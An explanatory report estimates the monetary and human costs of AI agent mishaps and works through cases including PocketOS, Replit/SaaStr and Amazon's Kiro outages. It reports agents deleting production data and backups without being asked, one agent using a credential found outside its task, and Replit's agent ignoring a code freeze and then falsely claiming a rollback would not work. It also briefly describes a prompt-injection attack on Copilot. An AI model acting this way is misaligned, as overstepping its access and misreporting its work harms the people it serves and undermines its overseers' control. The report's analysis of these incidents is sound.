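# What is known about the monetary and human costs of AI agent mishaps

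## What counts as an agent mishap and what counts as its cost

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, often over many steps, rather than only producing text. The tools can be a web browser, a company database, a cloud computing account or a payment service. People now use agents for work such as writing software, tidying files and shopping. Agents have deleted data, interrupted online services, spent money without approval and entered computer systems without authorization. Nobody has a reliable total for the cost of these mishaps. Figures exist for single events and for groups of surveyed companies, but the people who produced them meant different things by "agent", "incident" and "cost", so readers often can't compare the figures or add them up.

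### Agents and tool calls

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that drafts shared definitions for AI policy, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy and uses tools as needed. Agentic AI usually means several coordinated agents that break a task into parts and run for long periods with little supervision. The difference is minor for counting losses, so "agent" here covers both.

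The degree of autonomy matters more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly documented incidents by how much work the system completed between points of human involvement. The deployer sets that amount, so the same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

A language model produces only text, so an agent needs surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, to turn that text into action. The scaffolding gives the model a list of tools and scans its output for tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that name a tool and its inputs. It runs the tool, returns the result to the model as new input, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Some calls only read information, such as fetching a page or listing the files in a folder, while others change something. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard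 for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only hints about how the tool behaves.

A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. This required only steps that read, but Operator also took a step that writes by buying a dozen on the delivery service Instacart and charging about $31 to his card. As Wang and colleagues point out, an agent that could only report would have returned a list.

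### What makes an event a mishap

An agent mishap is an event in which a deployed or tested agent's own action causes unintended harm without an outside attacker triggering it. The egg case barely meets this definition. Four other kinds of event are harder to classify.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent follows them. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. The definition above does not count such a leak as a mishap, because an attacker set it off. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes any event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm, and prompt injection is its leading example.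 The broader definition suits the paper's aim of finding causes, since an agent that obeys whatever text it reads has a defect no matter who wrote the text. The narrower one works better for measuring costs, because the loss in an attack depends heavily on what the attacker was after, and an average over thefts and accidents together would describe neither. Its drawback is that it leaves out some losses that a more robust agent would have prevented.

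When a person acts on a chatbot's wrong advice, that is not an agent mishap either, because the person took the harmful step. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report costing A$440,000 to an Australian government department with fabricated references that a language model had helped to produce. People at the firm handed it over, and an outside academic found the errors after publication. A case at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, is harder to classify. Its support bot, replying to customers as "Sam", explained a login fault by citing a single-device policy that did not exist, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. The customers did the cancelling, but the bot itself sent the message through the company's official channel. Sending a message is an action, so this case counts. Decisions like these change totals a great deal. Wang and colleagues judged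 that the system took the lead in only 242 of the 695 incidents they collected.

A robotaxi that stops and blocks a road counts as an agent mishap because the vehicle acted, nobody attacked it, and it delayed the people behind it. Such mishaps should be counted separately, however. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent events, includes machines of this sort but leaves them out of its main count. Their costs should be kept separate too, because a collision has little in common with a deleted database, and exposure is naturally measured in miles for cars and in tasks for office agents.

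Even an alarming flaw is not a mishap if it has only been shown in a test, because nobody has lost anything yet. The definition includes the word "tested" to cover cases where an agent under test harms a real outsider, since the harm to them is the same as if the agent had been in service.

This last case depends on the distinction between realized harm, which a real party suffered, and possible harm. Kumar and colleagues apply the distinction strictly and class the Copilot demonstration as "demonstrated" because nobody documented harm to a customer. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* similarly distinguishes an "AI incident", which leads to harm, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly do so. Its list of harms covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An unwanted grocery order fits that list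 only loosely.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but was stopped or by chance caused none, as when an agent proposes to delete a folder and the user notices and refuses. Near misses rarely become known because they cost little or nothing, but they are useful for estimating how often costly mishaps might occur. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation, healthcare and industry run reporting systems that collect near misses alongside accidents.

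### The cost ledger

The cost of a mishap falls under three headings, less whatever comes back. Direct loss is the money, data or service that the agent's action itself destroyed or spent. Recovery cost is the staff time, outside help and replacement work needed to restore what was lost. Downstream loss falls on customers and other third parties, and includes lost business and legal claims. So:

*net cost = direct loss + recovery cost + downstream loss − whatever is recovered*

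An invented example shows why the headings matter. An agent starts cloud servers that nobody needs and runs up a bill of $6,000. Two engineers, each costing $400 a day, spend three days finding and closing them, which adds $2,400. The disruption slows a customer's website, and the firm gives the customer a $1,000 credit that covers its loss. The cloud provider refunds $4,000, so the net cost to the firm is $5,400. Yet a newspaper might honestly report $6,000, and the firm might honestly report $2,000, counting the refund but not its engineers' time or the customer's credit.

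The refund also shows that a cost estimate must specify whose costs it counts. It reduced the firm's loss by $4,000 but shifted some of the burden to the provider, which had paid to run the servers. For society as a whole, much of that money was transferred rather than recovered. Compensation is likewise a cost to the payer and a recovery for the recipient, so a total that includes both the payment and the original injury counts the same harm twice. Deleted data can also be double-counted. If staff rebuild a table, the cost is the rebuilding, and adding a separate "value of the data" inflates the figure. If nobody can rebuild it, the loss is the cost of doing without it.

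Wang and colleagues stress that the person who delegates a task, the person harmed and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. In one of their cases, an agent exploring what a gym's booking system would let it do removed another member from a waitlist and could not put that person back. The member had no connection with the agent or its user. The loss was trivial and nobody would bill for it, but a record of the user's own costs would not include it.

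Harm to people is counted separately from monetary cost because there is no agreed way to price it. It includes injury, distress, lost working time and the exposure of private data. Lost working time is the easiest to price, at least when an employer pays for the hours, but those hours should then be counted only as recovery cost. Time lost outside paid work has no wage to price it by. Distress is even harder to price. One user of Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a person's own computer, reportedly lost a folder of about 15 years of family photographs, which have no replacement price, while the agent tidied a desktop. For exposed data, the number of records is often known but the harm has no price. Lovable, an agent that builds websites, wrote login code with a flaw that left 18,697 user records open in one application, and the harm to each person depends on who looked at the data and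 what they did with it.

Such harms can at best be reported in their own units, such as people injured, hours lost or records exposed. Official reporting forms allow this but do not require it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for an incident report to the OECD's monitor or a national authority. Seven are mandatory, including the type of harm and its severity. The field for quantities, which covers economic losses, deaths, injuries, people affected and compensation, is optional, so a report can meet every requirement without containing any figures.

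### Attribution and denominators

Attribution means judging how much of a loss was caused by the agent rather than by permissions, backups or human decisions. Ezell and colleagues describe a causal chain made up of three kinds of factor. System factors come from development, such as training data or the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a tool with more access than the job needs. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. In one case they mention, a person gave an agent remote access to a user's computer, and the agent issued commands that left it unusable.

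Perset and colleagues offer categories for the same purpose, including direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and human error, and let the person filing the report tick as many as apply. That is sensible, but it doesn't assign each cause a percentage of the loss, and there may be no correct percentage to assign. If a deletion costs $100,000 because no backup exists, and would have cost $2,000 with one, then preventing the deletion would have saved $100,000 and having a backup would have saved $98,000. Together, those savings are almost twice the loss, so they can't be treated as shares of it. Most disputes over agent mishaps take this form. For example, when a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS using an access token meant for managing web domains, one could correctly blame either the agent or the token for the full loss.

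A mishap rate is the number of mishaps divided by a denominator, such as the number of agents, tasks or hours of use. Fifty deletions in a thousand tasks would be alarming, but the same number in a billion tasks might be fewer than human staff would cause. The expected cost of giving an agent one more task is the number of mishaps per task multiplied by the average cost of a mishap. A publicized disaster is evidence only about the average cost, and it is weak evidence because such a disaster is not a typical mishap.

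Developers hold the best data for the denominator of a mishap rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent and through its public programming interface. According to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outside recipients. That fraction does not measure mishaps, because irreversible actions are usually harmless; most sent emails are meant to be sent. Calculating a mishap rate would require counting the losses in the same interactions.

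### Four kinds of evidence

Cases made public by a victim, a journalist or a court can in principle provide a complete record of one event, with dates, sums and the sequence of actions. They can show that a kind of loss is possible and sometimes how large it gets, but not how often it happens. They also pass through a reporting filter, meaning that some events are more likely than others to become public because of their size, their novelty or who suffered them.

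Developers' disclosures can explain causes in more depth. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation, details of the tools, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working through a task. Outsiders seldom see any of this. A developer could also disclose how much its agents are used, which is needed to calculate a mishap rate. But it chooses what to publish, and its records cover only its own systems, so they may not show that a customer lost a week.

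Company surveys can cover mishaps that never became public, and a good survey could ask directly how much money and how many hours were lost. The meaning of a survey percentage depends on the survey base, the group of respondents it refers to. If 200 of 1,000 firms had an incident and 100 of those lost money, half of the firms with an incident lost money, but only 10% of all firms did. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as an incident, and may well include malicious emails and bad advice.

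Incident databases collect published events and label them by a common scheme, which makes them useful for seeing which kinds of failure recur and how they happen. They can't give rates. Wang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both warn that their counts cover only incidents that became public. The databases are also limited as a source on costs because, according to Wang and colleagues, neither of the two public repositories they drew on, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, records who bore the harm or whether it was reversible.

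## Deleted databases: PocketOS, Replit and similar losses

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small American firm that provides car rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The incident is one of the most fully documented public cases of an agent deleting a company's data. The founder and the cloud provider each published an account, and the two agree on nearly all the technical facts. Neither account estimated the financial loss.

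### From a test task to an empty volume

PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, separate from the production environment that serves customers. It encountered a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details the task relied on. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway.

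To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to send commands to an online service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he hadn't known that it also allowed control of everything else in the Railway account. The agent used the token in a single web request to delete a volume that held production data. Railway's servers deleted the volume within nine seconds, without a confirmation step.

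Wiping a Railway volume also deletes its backups, as the company's documentation warned, so PocketOS lost its recent backups along with the database. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it generated a long confession stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume. The confession made the story famous, but it is weak evidence about causes, because a language model can write a fluent explanation of an action even if something else produced the action. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* makes this point and recommends session logs instead. For that article, Crane shared his screen to show the log, the rules he had given the agent and the file that held the token. So someone other than Crane has seen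 the records, though ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and uses the case to advertise it.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, of Railway's developer relations team, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirmed the token and the request. He also said that people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but programs that sent the same instruction directly did not. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

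Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full access. Abdelwahab, however, listed narrower kinds, including tokens confined to one project or to one environment within it, and wrote that PocketOS had the widest kind. He also conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. A narrower token might not have helped much. Customers' web domains normally belong to the production environment, and a token confined to production could still have deleted the production volume unless Railway also limited it to domain work.

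Crane quoted Cursor's documentation, which advertised guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems, and he had written his own rules against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), published after the recovery, noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had addressed its part in the deletion. Without an account from Cursor, outsiders can't tell whether its guardrail was off, or was on but did not recognise a web request as dangerous.

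### Conflicts over the date, the outage and the data

The deletion happened on 24 April. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database give the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, called Sunday the day after the incident, apparently counting from Crane's post.

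The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor that records economic harm but no sum, gives the length of the outage as 30 hours. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the same figure and reports that Railway took two days to recover the data. The figure comes from Crane's post, where it is the time he had been waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote it. By then he had already restored the three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. PocketOS was most likely fully down for less than 30 hours and lacked its recent data for about two days.

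Reports also conflict on whether PocketOS recovered the missing three months of data. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover it, and HotHardware, in *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, put the loss at an estimated three months of records. Both match what Crane believed on Saturday. According to Leib, Crane posted on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back, and Tom's Hardware described the restoration as apparently complete. No outsider audited the restored database. But the agreement between Crane and Railway is good evidence that the recovery succeeded, because they had been quarrelling in public a day earlier and Crane had reason to object if bookings were still missing.

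Railway could restore the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. It isn't clear why the data was missing for two days. Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and had received a reply, yet he later praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out".

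### The ledger for PocketOS

The table applies the cost headings from the previous section to PocketOS. "Known" means that a party with direct knowledge stated the fact, even if nobody put a monetary value on it.

| Heading | Entry | What the record contains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | Three months of bookings and sign-ups | Deleted, then restored, according to Crane and Railway | Known |
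| Direct loss | Interrupted service | Full outage of under 30 hours; about two days without recent data | Estimated from the timeline |
| Recovery cost | Crane's own time | One full day spent helping customers rebuild bookings | Known in time, not money |
| Recovery cost | Matching accounts to payment records | "Weeks", as Crane forecast before the data came back | Estimated, probably too high |
| Recovery cost | Other staff at PocketOS and Railway | The restoration itself took about 30 minutes | Otherwise unpublished |
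| Recovery cost | Lawyers | Crane contacted counsel | Fee unpublished |
| Downstream loss | Rental firms' emergency work | Every customer was doing it, according to Crane | Hours and number of firms unpublished |
| Downstream loss | Lost rentals, cancelled subscriptions | Nothing | Unpublished |
| Recovered | Credits, compensation or insurance | Nothing | Unpublished |

Crane, Railway and the press reports named above gave no dollar figure for the PocketOS incident. The only sum in Crane's post, $57,000, refers to a different event, which he described as the deletion of a content management system (software for running a website) without naming a company or source. A reader who skims the post could easily mistake that figure for the PocketOS loss.

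The largest loss was probably working time. On the Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane and his customers rebuilt the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

It is hard to infer much from this without knowing how many customers PocketOS had, which Crane did not say. Suppose, for illustration, that each rental firm spent eight hours on emergency work at $25 an hour. The labour would have cost $4,000 if PocketOS had 20 customers and $100,000 if it had 500. Lost rentals would add to either figure.

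The contact with lawyers seems to have led to little public action. Crane mentioned it on the Saturday, when he still believed the data was permanently lost. After the recovery, he thanked Cooper and proposed that they improve Railway's tools together. In their coverage that week, ABC News and Tom's Hardware mentioned no claim against Railway, Cursor or Anthropic, though a private settlement or a later claim remains possible.

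Some social media users blamed Crane, arguing that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, according to the ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. He answered that nobody had given the agent the token and that it had found it. That is a fair description of how the deletion became possible, but Saturday was so bad because the firm's only independent copy of its data was three months old. Railway contributed to both problems by letting programs delete data without a delay. Nobody disputes that the agent sent the request, so the case is simpler than the Amazon outages, whose cause is disputed.

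### Replit and SaaStr

A similar loss happened earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission, but this was only a written instruction, and nothing in the system enforced it.

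The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the records, so the direct loss was close to nothing. The false statement could have been the most expensive part of the event if a less persistent customer had believed it and begun rebuilding more than a thousand records by hand.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. He also promised a review of what had gone wrong, and Replit began to separate development databases from those used by live applications. Nobody published the size of the refund or the hours that Lemkin lost. A refund of subscription charges would be based on what he had paid Replit, so it would not show how much the deletion cost him.

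The evidence is stronger here than for most similar incidents because Replit admitted that its agent deleted the database. The number of records and the account of the failed code freeze come from Lemkin's posts. The damage to third parties was probably small, since the application was new and SaaStr did not run its whole business on it, whereas PocketOS's customers ran theirs on PocketOS.

### Smaller cases

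HotHardware suggested that PocketOS was not the most severe case, citing a developer whose production setup, including 2.5 years of records, Claude had deleted earlier in 2026. The developer, Alexey Grigorev, runs a site for free online courses and published his own account. He had let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, operate a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and its command to remove some duplicate resources took down the live site, the database and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found another copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about a day later. By his account, the lasting expense was a better support contract that raised his Amazon bill by roughly a tenth. His records went back further than those PocketOS lost, but his loss looks less costly than that of PocketOS, whose customers had renters standing at the counter.

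In September 2026, the TechRadar article *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. Neither figure shows the size of the loss, because modern software projects often contain tens of thousands of small files that a standard tool can download again in a few minutes. Losing a few hundred original documents that had no copies would be worse. We can't estimate the loss without an inventory of what the files were and which of them had copies.

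In October 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that an agent had wiped the finished edit of a television series. The cost would depend on what else the production company had kept. If the editing project and the raw footage survived, an editor could export the series again. If only the footage survived, the company would have to pay for the editing twice. If neither survived, it would have to film again or abandon the series.

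Crane's post lists further cases involving Cursor. In December 2025 an agent deleted files and terminated running programs after its user told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that should have prevented this. According to Crane, another user asked Cursor to find duplicate articles, and it deleted a dissertation, the computer's operating system and personal data. This second case has weaker support, because Crane's account is second-hand and he was collecting examples against Cursor when he repeated it.

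Some of these cases are better corroborated than others. Railway confirmed the deletion at PocketOS and how it happened, but Crane is the only source for the harm to rental firms, and no car rental business has come forward with its own figures. For Grigorev's site, the dissertation and the 48,000 files, the user is the only source for both the event and its cause. Such stories would be easy to make up or exaggerate. There's no sign that any of these was invented, but a user can easily be wrong about the cause, particularly when the main source is the agent's own explanation.

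### Recoverability and the size of the loss

Deleting a database takes about as long whether the database holds yesterday's test data or a decade of medical records, and neither the number of files nor the age of the records does much to predict what the owner pays. The cost of a data deletion has two main parts:

*cost of a deletion ≈ (hours until restoration × cost per hour of working without the data) + cost of rebuilding whatever never comes back*

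PocketOS permanently lost little in the end, because Railway restored its data. The losses while the data was missing were large, and most were avoidable. Restoration took half an hour, but PocketOS waited about two days for it. For most of that time, a good copy sat in Railway's offsite storage while Crane and his customers rebuilt the same bookings by hand. Much the same thing nearly happened to Lemkin. A backup doesn't reduce these losses while its owner doesn't know about it or wrongly believes it is gone.

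The size of the loss also depends on the age of the backup. PocketOS had to reconstruct three months of bookings because its own copy was three months old. If the copy had been from the night before, the same deletion would have left less than a day's bookings to reconstruct.

Recoverability also depends on luck and on the provider's goodwill. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad reported a comparable loss after a command erased the contents of a live database. According to a reply, Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer then cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for engineers to look into the loss. In another thread, *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a storage volume in May 2026, after Railway had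 changed its deletion rules. According to the reply, a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours, but the reply offered no similar prospect for a volume that the user had wiped in place.

Neither thread shows that an agent was involved, and the second customer described the mistake as their own. The threads are still a useful comparison because people make the same errors as agents and suffer the same losses. They also suggest that the PocketOS outcome was not typical. Its founder's post drew more than 6.8 million views, by Leib's count, and the provider's chief executive dealt with the matter personally. A customer without that audience might wait longer or get nothing back.

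Whether a deleted database can be recovered depends partly on what the agent did. At PocketOS and on Grigorev's site, the agent's command deleted the ordinary backups along with the data. An agent with wide permissions can do this with a single call, which is a reason to keep at least one copy where no credential within the agent's reach can delete it, such as in a separate account with a different provider. That copy would limit the losses from a deletion, though it would not make one less likely.

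Railway's 48-hour delay works in a similar way. If an agent sent the same request today, the volume would go offline, but the owner would notice within minutes and could undo the deletion. The outage would last until someone did so, and the event would probably never become public.

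## Outages at Amazon and the dispute over their cause

On 20 February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had deleted part of a live system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, causing a 13-hour interruption to a service used by customers. Within a day Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error. Amazon has released no technical report on Kiro, so outsiders have only the accounts of anonymous employees and the company's press statements. In the PocketOS case, the founder and the cloud provider shared the blame, but each published a detailed account.

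### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings that the service ran on. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but this one didn't.

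Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

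These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Amazon did not deny in its post or its statement to The Decoder that Kiro had deleted the environment. It called the event "brief" without giving a duration. The *Financial Times* had already described the permissions and the missing approval. Both sides therefore accept that an engineer used an agent on a live system with too much access, but they disagree about which of these facts was the cause.

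Both accounts omit whether an engineer approved the deletion. Kiro asks for permission before acting by default, so someone had either turned that setting off or approved the deletion. If an engineer read the proposed deletion and approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If Kiro ran without asking, the engineer's error was to trust it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro ran without asking, but the remark covered two outages and is too vague to settle the question.

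The other outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

GeekWire also points out that Amazon sells agentic tools to AWS customers, which gives it a reason to blame the role rather than the agent. Amazon's employees may have had grievances too, but they were anonymous, so we can't know. Amazon's internal review of the outage might settle the dispute, but the company never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Stack counted roughly one full public post-mortem a year from AWS.

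Incident databases have recorded the dispute inconsistently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes both accounts, but its automated classification lists AI as the main cause. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes the outages to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. This matches neither side's account, since engineers had allowed the changes and the role permitted them. Any count of outages "caused by AI" that uses such labels therefore relies on judgments that no investigator made.

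Nobody has published a cost for the outage, but it was probably small. Customers lost the use of a spending report in one region, while AWS went on selling computing and storage throughout. For that reason, the roughly $210 million that AWS earns in 13 hours, based on the $35.6 billion GeekWire reports for its latest quarter, is not a useful estimate of the loss. The main costs were probably the engineers' time on the repair and the extra work created by the safeguards that followed, which included staff training and mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

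### The retail outages of March 2026

Two weeks later, on Thursday 5 March, shoppers on Amazon's site had trouble checking out and saw fluctuating prices from about 2 p.m. Eastern time. User reports on the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and fell below 650 by 8:16 p.m., according to CNA's *Amazon says it fixed issue that led to website outage for thousands*. Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". The outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the site in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

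The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technology, held a meeting about the outages. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the briefing note, which the *Financial Times* had seen. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one bad change did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Staff deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions, and Fortune (2026) attributes it to CNBC, which also saw the documents, so the deletion is well supported. The reason is unknown, though someone may have decided that the statement was wrong or embarrassing.

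Amazon then published a correction stating that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also said that AWS had no part in any of the outages and that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial assertions.

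Most of Amazon's correction and most of the briefing note can both be true. Amazon was describing outages within one week, whereas Treadwell's trend went back to the third quarter of 2025. A change can also be "AI-assisted" without containing any AI-written code, as the wiki case shows. Amazon did not say in the correction how many incidents since the previous summer involved AI tools.

The two sides also seem to disagree about new approval rules. According to the *Financial Times*, Treadwell wrote that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denied this. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* reports that internal documents obtained by Business Insider described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, which requires two people to review each change. If the reset covers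 every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped write it, Amazon could impose it and still truthfully deny having a rule aimed at AI.

By Amazon's account, a person acted on bad advice in the wiki incident, so it does not count as an agent mishap. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nonetheless draws a lesson about agents from the retail outages. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and includes AWS among the affected services, but Amazon denies both claims.

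### From lost orders to lost money

Unlike the Kiro outage, the retail outages have a count of the damage. The numbers come from documents that Business Insider obtained, and NDTV and The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* repeated them.

| | 2 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What shoppers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | Failed checkouts and missing prices for about six hours |
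| Lost orders | 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Other measure | 1.6 million website errors | 99% drop in US orders |
| Reported cause | Amazon's AI tool Q was one of the main contributors | Someone put a change live without the formal approval process |

The Indian Express places the six-hour outage on 2 March, but Amazon's apology and the Downdetector reports both date it to 5 March.

The documents, as reported, link AI only to the smaller of the two outages. Going by the reported causes, AI accounts for at most 120,000 of the week's 6.42 million lost orders, or about 2%. Amazon's correction doesn't date the wiki incident, but 2 March is the most likely date because Q had a part in that day's outage.

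The counts are fairly credible, since they come from documents that staff wrote for internal use, and Amazon's correction does not challenge them. They are still estimates, because a website can't record orders that nobody placed. Someone at Amazon must have compared actual orders with the number expected, but the press reports don't explain how. A 99% drop lasting six hours would imply a normal rate of a little over a million orders an hour, which an outsider would need Amazon's sales data to check.

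Even an accurate count of lost orders isn't a sum of money. A shopper who can't buy washing powder at three in the afternoon may buy it at nine, in which case Amazon has lost nothing except some goodwill. When the shopper goes elsewhere instead, Amazon loses what it would have kept after paying for the goods and delivery, which is far less than the price. So, roughly:

*Amazon's loss ≈ lost orders × share never placed later × margin per order + refunds and other clean-up costs*

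Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average order is worth $40, Amazon keeps $4 of it, and one shopper in five never comes back to place the order. The 6.3 million lost orders would then represent $252 million in sales but only about $5 million in lost margin, and the 120,000 orders would represent $4.8 million in sales and $96,000 in lost margin. If half the shoppers never came back, the lost margins would be two and a half times larger, but still a small fraction of the sales figures.

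The count also leaves out some costs. Some people presumably ordered on 2 March relying on a wrong delivery time, and any refunds they claimed would add to the cost. Independent merchants who sell through Amazon also lost profits that wouldn't appear in Amazon's accounts. Some of what Amazon and its merchants lost went to rival shops, so the net loss was smaller.

The safety reset also costs money. If each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week, and each change took an extra hour of an engineer's time, 13 weeks of the reset would take 43,550 hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $4.4 million, close to the hypothetical loss from the larger outage. Very little of that cost could fairly be attributed to AI, because the reset was a response to all the outages.

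### Four causes and several ways to divide the bill

Kiro's outage is the better case for working through attribution, because an agent did take the harmful step. At least four things contributed:

- Kiro deleted the environment, according to the *Financial Times*.
- The engineer's role allowed the deletion, as both sides agree.
- Nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon made peer review compulsory afterwards, which suggests that it had not been.
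- The service took 13 hours to come back, and no published account explains why it took so long.

Suppose, for illustration, that the outage cost $10,000 an hour, or $130,000 in total. Suppose also that it would not have happened without all three of Kiro's action, the broad access role and the missing review, and that a better recovery design would have ended it after one hour. The amount attributed to AI then depends on the rule for assigning costs to causes.

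| Rule | Reasoning | Cost assigned to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Last action | Kiro carried out the deletion | $130,000 |
| Faulty control | The role should not have allowed it | $0 |
| Shared contribution | Every necessary factor takes an equal part | $33,333 |
| Comparison with people, equal error rates | An engineer would have done the same as often | $0 |
| Comparison with people, agent errs four times as often | Three of every four such errors are extra | $97,500 |

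The figure for shared contribution uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The first hour of the outage required three factors, so Kiro's share is a third of $10,000. The other 12 hours also required a fourth, the slow recovery, so Kiro's share is a quarter of $120,000.

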